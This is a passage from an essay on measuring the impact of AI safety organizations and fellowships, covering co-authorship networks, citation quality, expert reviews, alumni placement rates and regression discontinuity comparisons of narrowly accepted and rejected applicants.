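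Reachability gives somewhat better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%. In a second network, which linked papers that shared authors, homophily was lower, at 71.2%. One person who writes a paper with each side can connect two groups of papers whose other authors never meet, so a few bridging papers can make a literature look more united than its authors are.

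The same method could be used on one organization, with insiders and outsiders in place of safety and ethics. It would show whether insiders increasingly co-author papers with outsiders, and which people or papers connect the two groups. To test how much the field depends on the organization, the evaluator could also remove its staff from the network and see whether the remaining researchers were still connected. If they were, the field could probably continue without the organization, though those researchers might never have met without it. The insider and outsider labels should come from staff lists and grant records, because defining insiders by co-authorship would bring back the circularity.

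A small field may not have enough papers for this. Roytburg and Miller left out authors with a single paper, which reduced their network from 20,690 people to 4,564. The same rule might leave almost nobody in a subfield of 45 papers. It would also remove most newcomers, whom a dedicated organization has particular reason to count.

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because people who write together engage fully with each other's research. They argue that citations are noisy, run in one direction and are an imperfect sign of how readers received an idea. They add that AI papers have many authors, which makes the co-authorship network dense. These are good reasons to use co-authorship to study a social divide. But an agenda paper may change the work of people who never meet its authors, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture such influence.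 An evaluator of a dedicated organization therefore needs citations as well, and has to check how well they measure influence.

### What a citation is worth

Many citations mean very little. Chubin and Moitra's 1975 classification, which *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reproduces, has six categories, ranging from citations of papers on which the new findings depend to citations of papers that the author rejects completely. A "perfunctory" citation falls between these and mentions a paper as related without commenting on it. Agenda papers probably attract many of these, because researchers need something to cite when they write in an introduction that a problem is important.

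Citations also tend to become more superficial as a paper ages. In *The changing role of cited papers over time*, Lin, van Eck and colleagues (2025) examined how some 220,000 papers cited 883 articles from the year 2000, each with at least 1,000 citations. Between 2000 and 2016, the proportion of citations in the first third of the text rose from 36% to 56%, and the proportion of references mentioned only once in the text rose from 63% to 75%. Figures for such highly cited articles may not carry over to a small field, but 48 outside papers in year five may represent less than four times the engagement of 12 in year one.

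Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, tries to identify citations that use or extend the earlier work, which it labels influential. According to *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications in Computer Science* (2024), it gave this label to 4.8% of the citations in a large dataset, whereas the research behind the method had found 14.6%. For the 48 outside papers, these rates would give about two or seven influential citations. With numbers this small, reading the 48 papers would be better.

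Critical citations are a smaller problem. *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) classified 762,355 citations in an immunology journal and found 2.4% of them negative. The criticized papers were generally more prominent than the others, and the critics were often socially close to the people they criticized. Such citations can reasonably stay in the count, since someone who disputes an agenda in detail is working on its problem. The evaluator should still check how many there are, because in an extreme case they can be most of the total. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 838 of 1,153 works citing Wakefield's retracted article on vaccination and autism did so negatively.

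Even a favourable citation doesn't mean that anyone has tested the work. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the sample is small and nobody may have had time to attempt a replication of a new paper.

Citation indexes also miss much of the discussion on forums. Google Scholar lists only some posts from the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community, as *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* describes. Insiders probably write more of the missing posts than outsiders, so the gap makes the share of citations from outside look higher than it is. It also lowers the citation counts of organizations that publish their best ideas as posts, because few people will cite those posts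 in a form that an index can find.

### Ideas that no longer need a citation

A very successful idea can become so familiar that people no longer feel any need to cite its source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) gives the example of Fisher's 1925 work, which scientists rarely cite even though it laid the foundations for many of today's statistical methods.

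Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, estimated how much credit disappears in this way. They used machine learning to find phrases that refer to only one discovery, then counted the papers that used such a phrase without citing the discovery's founding papers. They did this for 343 topics in physics. On average, a founding paper had 0.98 of these hidden citations for every ordinary one. The paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 for every ordinary one, though they regard their figures for individual papers as provisional.

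The chance that a paper mentioning a topic would also cite its source fell by about 20% over 20 years. It was also lower for more widely discussed topics, as Merton's account would predict. The same thing happens in computer science, including in newer subjects such as deep reinforcement learning. Some of the citations go to reviews and textbooks instead. If researchers begin to cite someone else's survey rather than an organization's agenda paper, the agenda paper's citations will fall even while its ideas are spreading.

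This probably affects the outside share too. Insiders know where an idea came from and have reasons to keep citing its source, so outsiders are likely to stop first. To detect the missing citations, an evaluator can search the full text of papers for the organization's terms and count the outside papers that use them without a citation, though this works only for distinctive phrases. It also helps to ask researchers which words they use, because Meng and colleagues found that 78.8% of founding papers lacked the relevant phrase in their title or abstract. Other people had usually coined it later.

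A young organization can't easily explain a low citation count by saying that its ideas have become common knowledge. The founding papers in the physics study averaged 434 ordinary citations each. An agenda paper with 30 citations after five years is much more likely to be obscure than common knowledge. The full-text search can help show which is true, since an idea that everyone knows should appear in many papers that don't cite the agenda paper.

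### Asking outside experts

Citations show that outsiders noticed an organization's work, but they seldom show what those outsiders thought of it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked some outsiders about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted mainly to agent foundations. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy. Seven computer science professors, one graduate student, and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers reviewed four of them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

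Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by comparing the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but recommended $500,000.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the review could hardly distinguish good work from bad. But an organization that had made no progress would also have had good reason to make that prediction.

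Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The review concerned logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Of the five results, this was the only one that no outsider had reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, and when it added about $2.65 million in 2019, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

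One difficulty was finding people who were both qualified and independent. One paper had a single outside reviewer because so few people had the right background. Among the advisers, Paul Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, but he had also collaborated with MIRI. People who understood the work may have thought better of it, or those who liked this kind of work may have been the ones who stayed with it. Any small field will have the same problem, since most people who know enough to judge an organization will have some connection to it.

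The reviewers were also judging MIRI's research, not its effect on the field, which Open Philanthropy considered separately. It credited MIRI with inspiring and assisting other researchers, but believed that MIRI's way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk. No citation count would include those who stayed away. For a dedicated organization, it might be more useful to give reviewers a sample of outside papers that cite its work and ask them to guess how each paper would differ if the organization had never existed.

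## Where alumni work

The influence of an agenda paper is hard to trace, but an organization that runs a fellowship knows who its fellows were and can find out where they went. Evaluators usually summarize the answer as a placement rate:

placement rate = alumni in qualifying jobs ÷ all alumni

To calculate the share of alumni who work in its field, an organization has to decide who counts as an alumnus, which jobs qualify and when to check, and then find the alumni or persuade them to answer a survey. An organization dedicated to one AI safety problem should expect a lower share than the general training programmes that publish most of these figures, because only jobs on that problem qualify.

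### Choices behind a rate

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, with 49% describing themselves as working or interning and 29% doing alignment research independently.

Whether independent research counts as a placement is debatable, because some independent researchers have a grant and steady collaborators while others are looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Excluding independent researchers would lower the placement rate from 78% to 49%.

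Respondents also classified their own work, and an evaluator might have classified it differently. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. But one described the job as alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and another was working on startups meant to improve AI safety. MATS first listed five such alumni, then removed two who hadn't finished the programme within the period the survey covered. With only 72 respondents, moving one person in or out of a category changes its rate by more than a percentage point.

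The date matters because people take time to find work. *Our impact*, the employment charity Generation's account of its results in 17 countries, gives a placement rate of 73% at three months and 83% within six months. The 83% may include people who found a job and then lost it. Unlike a rate "at" a given date, a rate "within" a period can't fall as the period gets longer.

According to MATS, 61% of the scholars who continued into the extension phase of its early 2024 programme were working full time on AI safety within five months. But only 6% were at technical safety organizations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for PhDs and 17% had not found employment. Anyone who saw only the 61% would probably think many more of them had jobs. A year later, some of the independent researchers may have found jobs and others may have given up, so it would be better to survey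 every cohort at the same interval, perhaps 18 months after the fellowship.

MATS's headline figure has stayed at 80% while the group it describes has changed. In the call for its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In the call for summer 2026, it gave about 80% for alumni in general, and in a later call it went back to those who had graduated before 2025. All three statements may be true, but for the rate to stay the same in the wider group, people who had only recently finished would have had to find work much faster than earlier alumni did.

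### Alumni who don't reply

The 72 replies to the 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni, so about 85 people did not answer. Assuming that none of them, or all of them, were working on alignment gives the lowest and highest possible rates:

lowest rate = 0.46 × 78% ≈ 36%

highest rate = 36% + 54% = 90%

Without the independent researchers, the range is 23% to 77%. Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to be working on alignment as those who did, the rate for everyone was about 57%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true rate was probably below 78%, but the survey can't show how far below.

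Looking people up online avoids the need for replies, but it also misses some alumni. One researcher went through the profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that about 80% were now working in AI safety. The figure is rough because AI tools extracted some of the data and the researcher judged quickly and subjectively whether each job was in AI safety. The dataset also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all alumni. If it covers a third, the rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the missing alumni work in AI safety, to 93%, if all of them do.

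People who mention a fellowship on their profiles are unlikely to be typical of all fellows. The dataset has 218 MATS alumni, while MATS counts 446 fellows, and a reader suggested that people who leave AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profiles. Both the dataset and MATS's survey probably miss the people who left, so the close match between this 80% and the survey's 78% is not very reassuring.

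The dataset is more useful for showing how often people go through several programmes. Of the 647 alumni, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, 12.4% before and 11.1% after. At ERA, a research fellowship, 17 of 84 alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 at MATS. A second fellowship keeps someone in the field for a few months, but it is a weak sign of lasting growth. Counting it as a placement would make programmes that send alumni to one another look successful.

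Adding up the programmes' results is also misleading, because it counts repeat fellows more than once. The nine fellowships' totals add up to 665, which is 18 more than the number of alumni, presumably because some people appear under two programmes. Asya Bergal describes the career of Catherine, who came across 80,000 Hours before university, joined a student group at Oxford, and did fellowships at ERA and then at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, before applying to Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours, the student group, ERA and GovAI could each reasonably report her as a success, so adding their results together would count her four times.

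### What programmes publish

In September 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes. None had published a comparison group or fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their results. BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates found impactful roles within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. Some of the highest figures appeared only in recruitment posts or appeals for donations. The Talos Fellowship's 70% was one of these, though Talos did give the underlying numbers (58 of 83).

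Because the programmes lack comparison groups, nobody can tell from a placement rate whether a programme trains people well or merely selects people who would have done well without it. All 17 turn away most of their applicants, so they could compare the people they accepted with those they narrowly rejected.

ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps in AI safety, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome, and an attempt to estimate results for the people who didn't reply. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

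MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, its main funder, had investigated its impact in detail more than once but hadn't published the results. If so, Coefficient Giving knows more than the audit could show, but nobody else can check its reasoning. MATS also objected to the standard, saying that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and that it doesn't expect every hire to be one that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

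Helping people enter the field sooner is a reasonable goal, but a placement rate doesn't measure it. Someone who would have found the same job two weeks later counts as much as someone who would have needed two years. The time from application to first safety job would be a better measure if there were a similar group to compare it with. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni told MATS that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These are guesses about publications rather than jobs, but they are at least estimates of acceleration.

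### When a placement adds someone to the field

A placement adds to a field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the post would not have gone to someone equally good. For a headcount, the second condition must be that the post would otherwise have stayed empty, since anyone else who filled it would have counted the same. If the other candidate was somewhat weaker, the placement still improves the quality of the field, which a headcount doesn't measure. The candidate who loses the post may also find another one in the field, and the net effect then depends on what happens to the person who would have had that one.

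Suppose that 50 alumni find posts. Without the programme, 40% of them would not have joined the field, and half of the posts would have stayed empty. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that the programme added 10 people. But the conditions are probably related, since outstanding candidates are hard to replace and are also likely to have found their own way in. The invented numbers below have the same averages:

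| Alumni | Would not have joined otherwise | Posts that would have stayed empty | People added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 strongest | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 25 others | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| All 50 | 40% | 50% | 7 |

The programme added seven people rather than ten. To count this correctly, an evaluator has to ask both questions about the same placement. No published evaluation of these programmes seems to have done this.

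The evidence on the first condition is limited and hard to interpret. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. The auditor took this as a sign that MATS may attract people who would have entered the field anyway. That may well be true of them, but people who saw MATS as their only way in would also have been willing to come unpaid. Among alumni who had got past a first interview, 8% said MATS had contributed nothing, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize. These answers suggest that MATS helped its alumni compete for jobs, but someone else may have lost out on each job they won.

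Only employers know much about the second condition. 80,000 Hours has come closest to asking them, reporting 15 headhunting cases in which an organization hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. A dedicated organization could ask everyone who hires its fellows what they would have done if the candidate hadn't applied. Long vacancies and repeated advertisements would also suggest that a post was hard to fill.

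Whether hiring alumni adds people to the field probably depends on seniority. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, thinks it is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. She also estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, whereas McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field in 2025. Unless junior posts multiply very quickly, many of these fellows will compete for jobs that others could do. Programmes still save employers time by identifying good candidates, even when this adds nobody to the field.

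### Asking people what changed their careers

Coefficient Giving's survey was more careful than many. Bergal explains that respondents listed their four main influences without being given options, and that answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". Of the 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organization that Coefficient Giving was funding. University groups came first, at 25%. Conferences run by the effective altruism community had 12%, and only six respondents (2%) named MATS.

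MATS was young and small in 2023, so this result doesn't settle how effective it was. The result may also reflect the career stage at which people encounter a programme. A student group reaches people who haven't chosen a career yet, while a research fellowship often reaches people who have already decided to work on AI safety. The fellowship then reports the placement, even if the student group did more to bring the person into the field.

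A programme can also influence someone without making a counterfactual difference, since a person can truthfully name four programmes when any one of them would have been enough. Marius Hobbhahn, another of the people Bergal describes, trained in machine learning to prepare for safety work and was already doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in 2023, so MATS didn't bring him into the field. But he says that Apollo Research, which he later founded, would not exist without MATS.

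An assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, comes closer to estimating how many people a programme adds. The camp's organizers commissioned it from Arb Research, whose directors were themselves alumni of the camp. Holton and Yagudin received survey replies from 24 participants, about a tenth of the total, and looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp. Their results, published in January 2024, depend heavily on what one counts:

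| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents with work or side projects in AI safety | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Tracked participants with a publication in AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | 48% |
| Tracked participants who first published on these subjects after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Tracked participants who plausibly changed career because of the camp | 8 of 101 | 8% |
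| Participants who called the camp pivotal, if no non-respondent would have | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

A programme would normally advertise a figure like the 71%, which is about nine times the 8% that Holton and Yagudin mainly relied on. They concluded that the camp turns 5–10% of its participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Holton had expected almost no real changes of direction and was surprised by how many there were.

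The 8% counts the 21 people who first published after the camp (not counting their camp projects), minus those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields. This filter is sensible, but every researcher has a first publication at some point, and the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge. Some of the eight might therefore have started publishing without it. On the other hand, the method misses anyone who joined the field because of the camp but doesn't publish. The assessment is still more informative than a placement rate because it is meant to exclude people who would have joined the field anyway.

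Holton and Yagudin put the cost of each added researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, assuming 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The lower figure combines the smallest budget with a 5% success rate, and the higher one combines the largest budget with a 10% rate, which implies that more money would double the rate. The full range from these assumptions is $6,000 to $60,000. At the 1.6% rate in the table, the same budgets would put the cost per added researcher at about $37,000 to $187,000. For comparison, they found that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was paying about $53,000 a year to people building their skills in AI safety.

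### Who pays for the post

The value of an added researcher also depends on who pays them after their training. Holton and Yagudin point out that if a company or a government pays, the donors who funded the training get the later research for free. If the same donors have to pay, the new researcher competes with established ones for the donors' money.

A job at an AI company usually brings new money into the field, and it shows that a commercial employer values the fellow's skills. But a company with many applicants would probably have filled the post anyway, and it can move its staff to other work. One alumnus in the 2024 survey was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds new models. For a neglected problem, a company creating a new post would be stronger evidence of growth than a fellow joining a general safety team.

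Universities can draw on public research money, and their staff teach students who may never have heard of the organization. One alumnus told MATS about getting other people at their university interested in alignment, and about an adviser there who was going to offer a course on safety. Another was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. PhD students will need another job within a few years, and their supervisors may steer them towards other subjects. A permanent professorship is much stronger evidence of growth, because a professor can spend decades supervising students on the problem.

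In the nine-fellowship dataset, most alumni who still work in AI safety are at nonprofits. A nonprofit may let them work directly on the problem, but it often depends on the same few donors as the fellowship that trained them. A rise in nonprofit jobs may therefore mean only that those donors are spending more. Jobs at the dedicated organization need to be counted separately, because it could reach a 100% placement rate by hiring all its own fellows.

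### Whether alumni still work on the problem

An employer's name rarely shows whether an alumnus still works on the dedicated organization's problem. GovAI (2026) reports that alumni of its programmes have taken roles in Washington think tanks. Those who work on AI policy have enlarged GovAI's field, but think tanks may also employ people to work on trade or defence.

Recent papers and job descriptions can help establish whether alumni still work on the problem, although people on confidential projects may have little to show. Asking alumni how much of the past month they spent on the problem is usually simpler. Someone who has stopped working on it may still be useful, for instance by persuading a company's safety team to take it seriously, but that is a different effect and shouldn't raise the head count.

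Suppose an organization has trained 40 fellows and 32 of them work in AI safety, a placement rate of 80%. Twelve of the 32 still work on the organization's own problem, and five of those twelve are on its staff. The other seven, 17.5% of the fellows, work on the problem elsewhere, and some of them might have done so without the fellowship. If four of the seven are academics who spend one day a week on it and the other three work on it full time, the seven amount to fewer than four full-time researchers.

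## Comparing accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected

An evaluator can find out what fellows would have done without a fellowship by comparing them with applicants who were narrowly rejected. AI safety fellowships usually score their applicants, so they can already identify this group. The September audit found no published comparison of this kind, and no programme seems to have published one since.

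Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would be misleading, because the programme picked the people it expected to do well. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Applicants with 90 are probably much stronger than those with 50, but applicants with 70 are hardly different from those with 69, and small differences in how reviewers scored them might have reversed their order. If the applicants with 70 find jobs in the field much more often than those with 69, the fellowship is the likely reason.

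### The jump at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity turns this idea into an estimate. The evaluator plots outcomes against scores, fits a line on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff itself:

effect at the cutoff = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

In symbols, if Y is the outcome, S the score and c the cutoff:

τ = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

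The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below.

Suppose that 50% of the accepted applicants who scored 70–74 are working in the field 18 months later, compared with 30% of the rejected applicants who scored 65–69. A simple near-miss comparison gives an effect of 20 percentage points. But the accepted group scored five points higher on average, and stronger applicants find jobs more easily with or without a fellowship. If the placement rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, the difference in scores accounts for five of the 20 percentage points, leaving a jump of 15 at the cutoff.

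The estimate is valid if nobody can push an applicant precisely over the cutoff and nothing except acceptance changes there. Evaluators can partly check this by looking for a pile-up of applicants just above the cutoff, or a sudden difference in earlier experience between applicants on either side of it. Either one suggests that staff raised their favourites' scores.

In practice, some applicants decline their offers and others get in despite scoring below the cutoff. The evaluator can account for this with a fuzzy design, which divides the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in attendance. If 80% of those just above the cutoff attend and 20% of those just below it do, a 15-point jump in outcomes implies that attending has an effect of 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25 percentage points. This estimate applies only to people whose attendance depended on which side of the cutoff they fell, and it is valid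 only if passing the cutoff affects careers solely through attendance.

### Dutch grants and Chilean start-ups

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design to study grants of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD in the Netherlands. The funder ranked the applicants and paid everyone above a strict threshold. Bol and colleagues compared the two applicants just above each threshold with the two just below it:

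| Later outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Applicants in other neighbouring ranks didn't differ from each other in this way, so the gap is hard to explain by ability. After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants. The grant helped people win more funding and become professors, but it had no measurable effect on their publications or citations. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) describes a similar pattern among British applicants overall, though women who won grants did gain citations. A fellowship could likewise raise its alumni's placement rate without improving their research.

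Other researchers repeated the Dutch analysis on 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America and found a much smaller effect. Overall, 26% of the applicants who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to reflect whom the funders chose, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between all fellows and all rejected applicants.

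The same researchers looked at an earlier finding that narrowly rejected applicants who tried again were cited more than the winners. They suggest this happened because the better-cited rejected applicants were the ones who tried again. An evaluator who compared only the fellows and narrowly rejected applicants still working in AI safety would risk the same mistake, so the comparison has to include everyone near the cutoff, even those who left the field.

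A start-up accelerator is more like a fellowship than a grant is, because it takes people in cohorts and offers them contacts and advice. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied 3,258 applicants to Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gave young companies about $40,000 and shared office space. Companies that took part were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise money afterwards than those that did not. But among applicants close to the acceptance cutoff, the study found no evidence that the money and office space had any effect.

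This is weaker evidence against the programme than it sounds. Some companies declined their places and the government favoured certain lower-ranked companies, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. Estimating the effect of taking part therefore means dividing the difference between the two groups by 0.17, which makes both the difference and its error about six times as large. The results also varied in size and even in sign with the method, so the programme might have had a substantial effect that the study could not detect.

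Start-Up Chile also ran a school for a few of the participants, who got regular guidance and introductions as well as the money. Companies pitched to judges for places, and staff generally rejected those that scored below 3.6. The acceptance rate was 8% for scores of 3.1–3.5 and 54% for 3.6–4.0. Near this cutoff, the school raised a company's chance of getting further funding by an estimated 21 percentage points. The estimate is fragile because only 59 companies attended the school. Its p-value was 0.074, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and rose to 0.115 when Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee left out an influential company.

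They searched LinkedIn, Facebook and a business database to find out what had happened to the rejected companies. They also surveyed all applicants, but only 9% answered. An evaluator of a fellowship could rely on similar searches, because jobs and papers are usually public.

### The nearest study in this community

Nobody has used a cutoff to study an AI safety fellowship, but Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) used a comparison group to evaluate EAGxAustralia, a 2023 conference for the effective altruism community. They surveyed attendees before the conference and six months after it, and compared their changes with those of people who had not attended. The survey had 20 numerical measures, such as how many events people went to, how much they donated and whether they had applied for jobs at effective altruism organizations.

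The only significant difference was in donations, which fell among people who did not attend. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this was due to the timing of the surveys. The first covered the end of the Australian financial year and the second did not, so people who donate once a year seemed to have stopped. With 20 measures, chance alone would produce about one false positive at the 5% level.

They concluded that the conference probably had no large, lasting effect on most of what they measured. That may be right, but the study was small, with 38 attendees and 40 others. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, equivalent to a fifth of the attendees moving up one point. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group.

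The groups were also quite different to begin with. Attendees averaged about 13 friends in the community, while the others averaged five. The conference had an admissions process, so its organizers could have compared applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, though they might not have found enough of them.

### How many applicants it takes

Return to the example in which 50% of accepted applicants and 30% of near-misses find jobs in the field. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

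n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.4 is the average of the two placement rates. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people, about 356 per group for 40% against 30%.

These figures are for a simple comparison of two rates. A discontinuity design needs more people because it estimates the outcome right at the cutoff, using data from only one side for each estimate. If scores are spread evenly and the evaluator fits a straight line on each side, it needs four times as many people, or about 370 per side. If crossing the cutoff changes attendance by only 60 percentage points, a 20-point effect of attending produces a 12-point jump at the cutoff, and the design needs roughly a thousand people per side.

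Few fellowships have nearly this many applicants close to the cutoff. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's admissions data. Comparing 60 people from the waiting list with the 60 weakest fellows would give about a 60% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 30%. Pooling two cohorts would provide enough people for this simple comparison, but not for a discontinuity design.

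A dedicated organization usually has far fewer fellows near the acceptance cutoff. If it takes 15 fellows a year and five of them are close to the cutoff, it would need about 19 years to collect 93 such fellows.

The auditor's answer is to pool applicants from several programmes and measure each person's score as its distance from the cutoff of the programme they applied to. This would give an average effect across the programmes, but it could not show which ones work. It could also understate the effect of doing a fellowship rather than none at all, because someone narrowly rejected by one programme may well be a fellow at another. More than a fifth of the alumni in the nine-fellowship dataset had done at least two fellowships.

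Pooling with general programmes also changes what a dedicated organization measures. The outcome they share is a job in AI safety, but the organization needs to know whether its fellows took up its particular problem.

### Objections from the programmes

The audit led to a long discussion of whether fellowships could or should do this. Someone who works with ML4Good objected that the design measures the effect on the wrong people. ML4Good might admit 15 participants, but it runs the camp mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates doesn't show how the camp affects those three.

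The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without the programme, so it may make the most difference for those near the bar. Start-Up Chile's school offers some support for this. Its estimated effect near the bar was larger than the overall gap between companies that attended and those that did not, and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee suggest that borderline companies had fewer other ways to get the same help. But a fellowship might do more good by saving an outstanding researcher six months than by recruiting an average one. The auditor accepted that the estimate is more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

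MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and it can't make them accept people they don't want. It also believes very advanced AI may be only a few years away, so a weaker cohort would be a serious loss, and results that take 6 to 18 months to appear would come late. The auditor pointed out that a study of past applicants wouldn't require MATS to change any admissions.

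That answers the worry about cohorts well, but the mentors' choices still complicate the analysis. In summer 2026, MATS used a composite score to reduce its pool to about 600, and then each research stream ranked its own applicants. The streams almost never ranked anyone from the bottom of the 600, so crossing the composite cutoff hardly changed an applicant's chance of a place. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, part of the same analysis, describes other routes by which some people got past that cutoff. An evaluator would do better to compare the last person each stream accepted with the first it turned down, although this means combining dozens of small cutoffs.

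The design works with any cutoff that applicants near it could easily have landed on either side of, even if the cutoff is a quality standard, as Start-Up Chile's bar of 3.6 was. One objection was that cutoffs aren't always arbitrary, since ML4Good may find that 15 of 100 applicants meet its standard, and would have taken 25 if 25 had met it. But the objector agreed that the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates probably differ little. The design would have a problem if staff looked at the scores first and put the bar in a natural gap between good and mediocre applicants.

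Other evidence also suggests that rankings are noisy. In three MATS cohorts, application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. These fellows had already passed a demanding selection process, which makes prediction harder, but the same is true of applicants just above and below a cutoff. In another case, a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. One of the two eventual stars was below average in the first ratings.

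If rankings near the cutoff are mostly noise, a programme could admit some people by lottery. One commenter suggested this for a single MATS round, then conceded that it would be harsh on a top candidate who lost a place at a critical point in their career. Another thought a lottery would be fair enough if the programme announced the rules in advance, and proposed giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified.

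Limiting the lottery to borderline candidates whom a mentor was willing to take would remove most of the unfairness and most of MATS's worry about wasting its mentors' time. A lottery would also need far fewer people than a discontinuity design. When chance decides who gets in, the analysis doesn't have to correct for how outcomes vary with application scores, so 93 people per group would be enough. If the lottery accepted 20 people and rejected 20 in each round, that would take five rounds.

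Privacy law may be a more serious obstacle to using old applications, because people submitted them to get a place, not to take part in research on their careers. The auditor advises programmes either to ask past applicants for consent or to document a legitimate interest in the research. In both cases, they should remove names and report no individual results. Asking for consent could bias the comparison, because rejected applicants have less reason to agree. A consent checkbox on future application forms would avoid much of this bias, since people would answer before they knew the decision.

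A programme could also analyse its own data privately and publish only a flattering result. Several people therefore wanted programmes to preregister their studies, which means publishing which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them before anyone sees the data. One suggested that the people who classify careers shouldn't know who was accepted. Many fellows list the fellowship on their LinkedIn profiles, so someone else would have to remove that line first.

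### Posts, rejections and people who never applied

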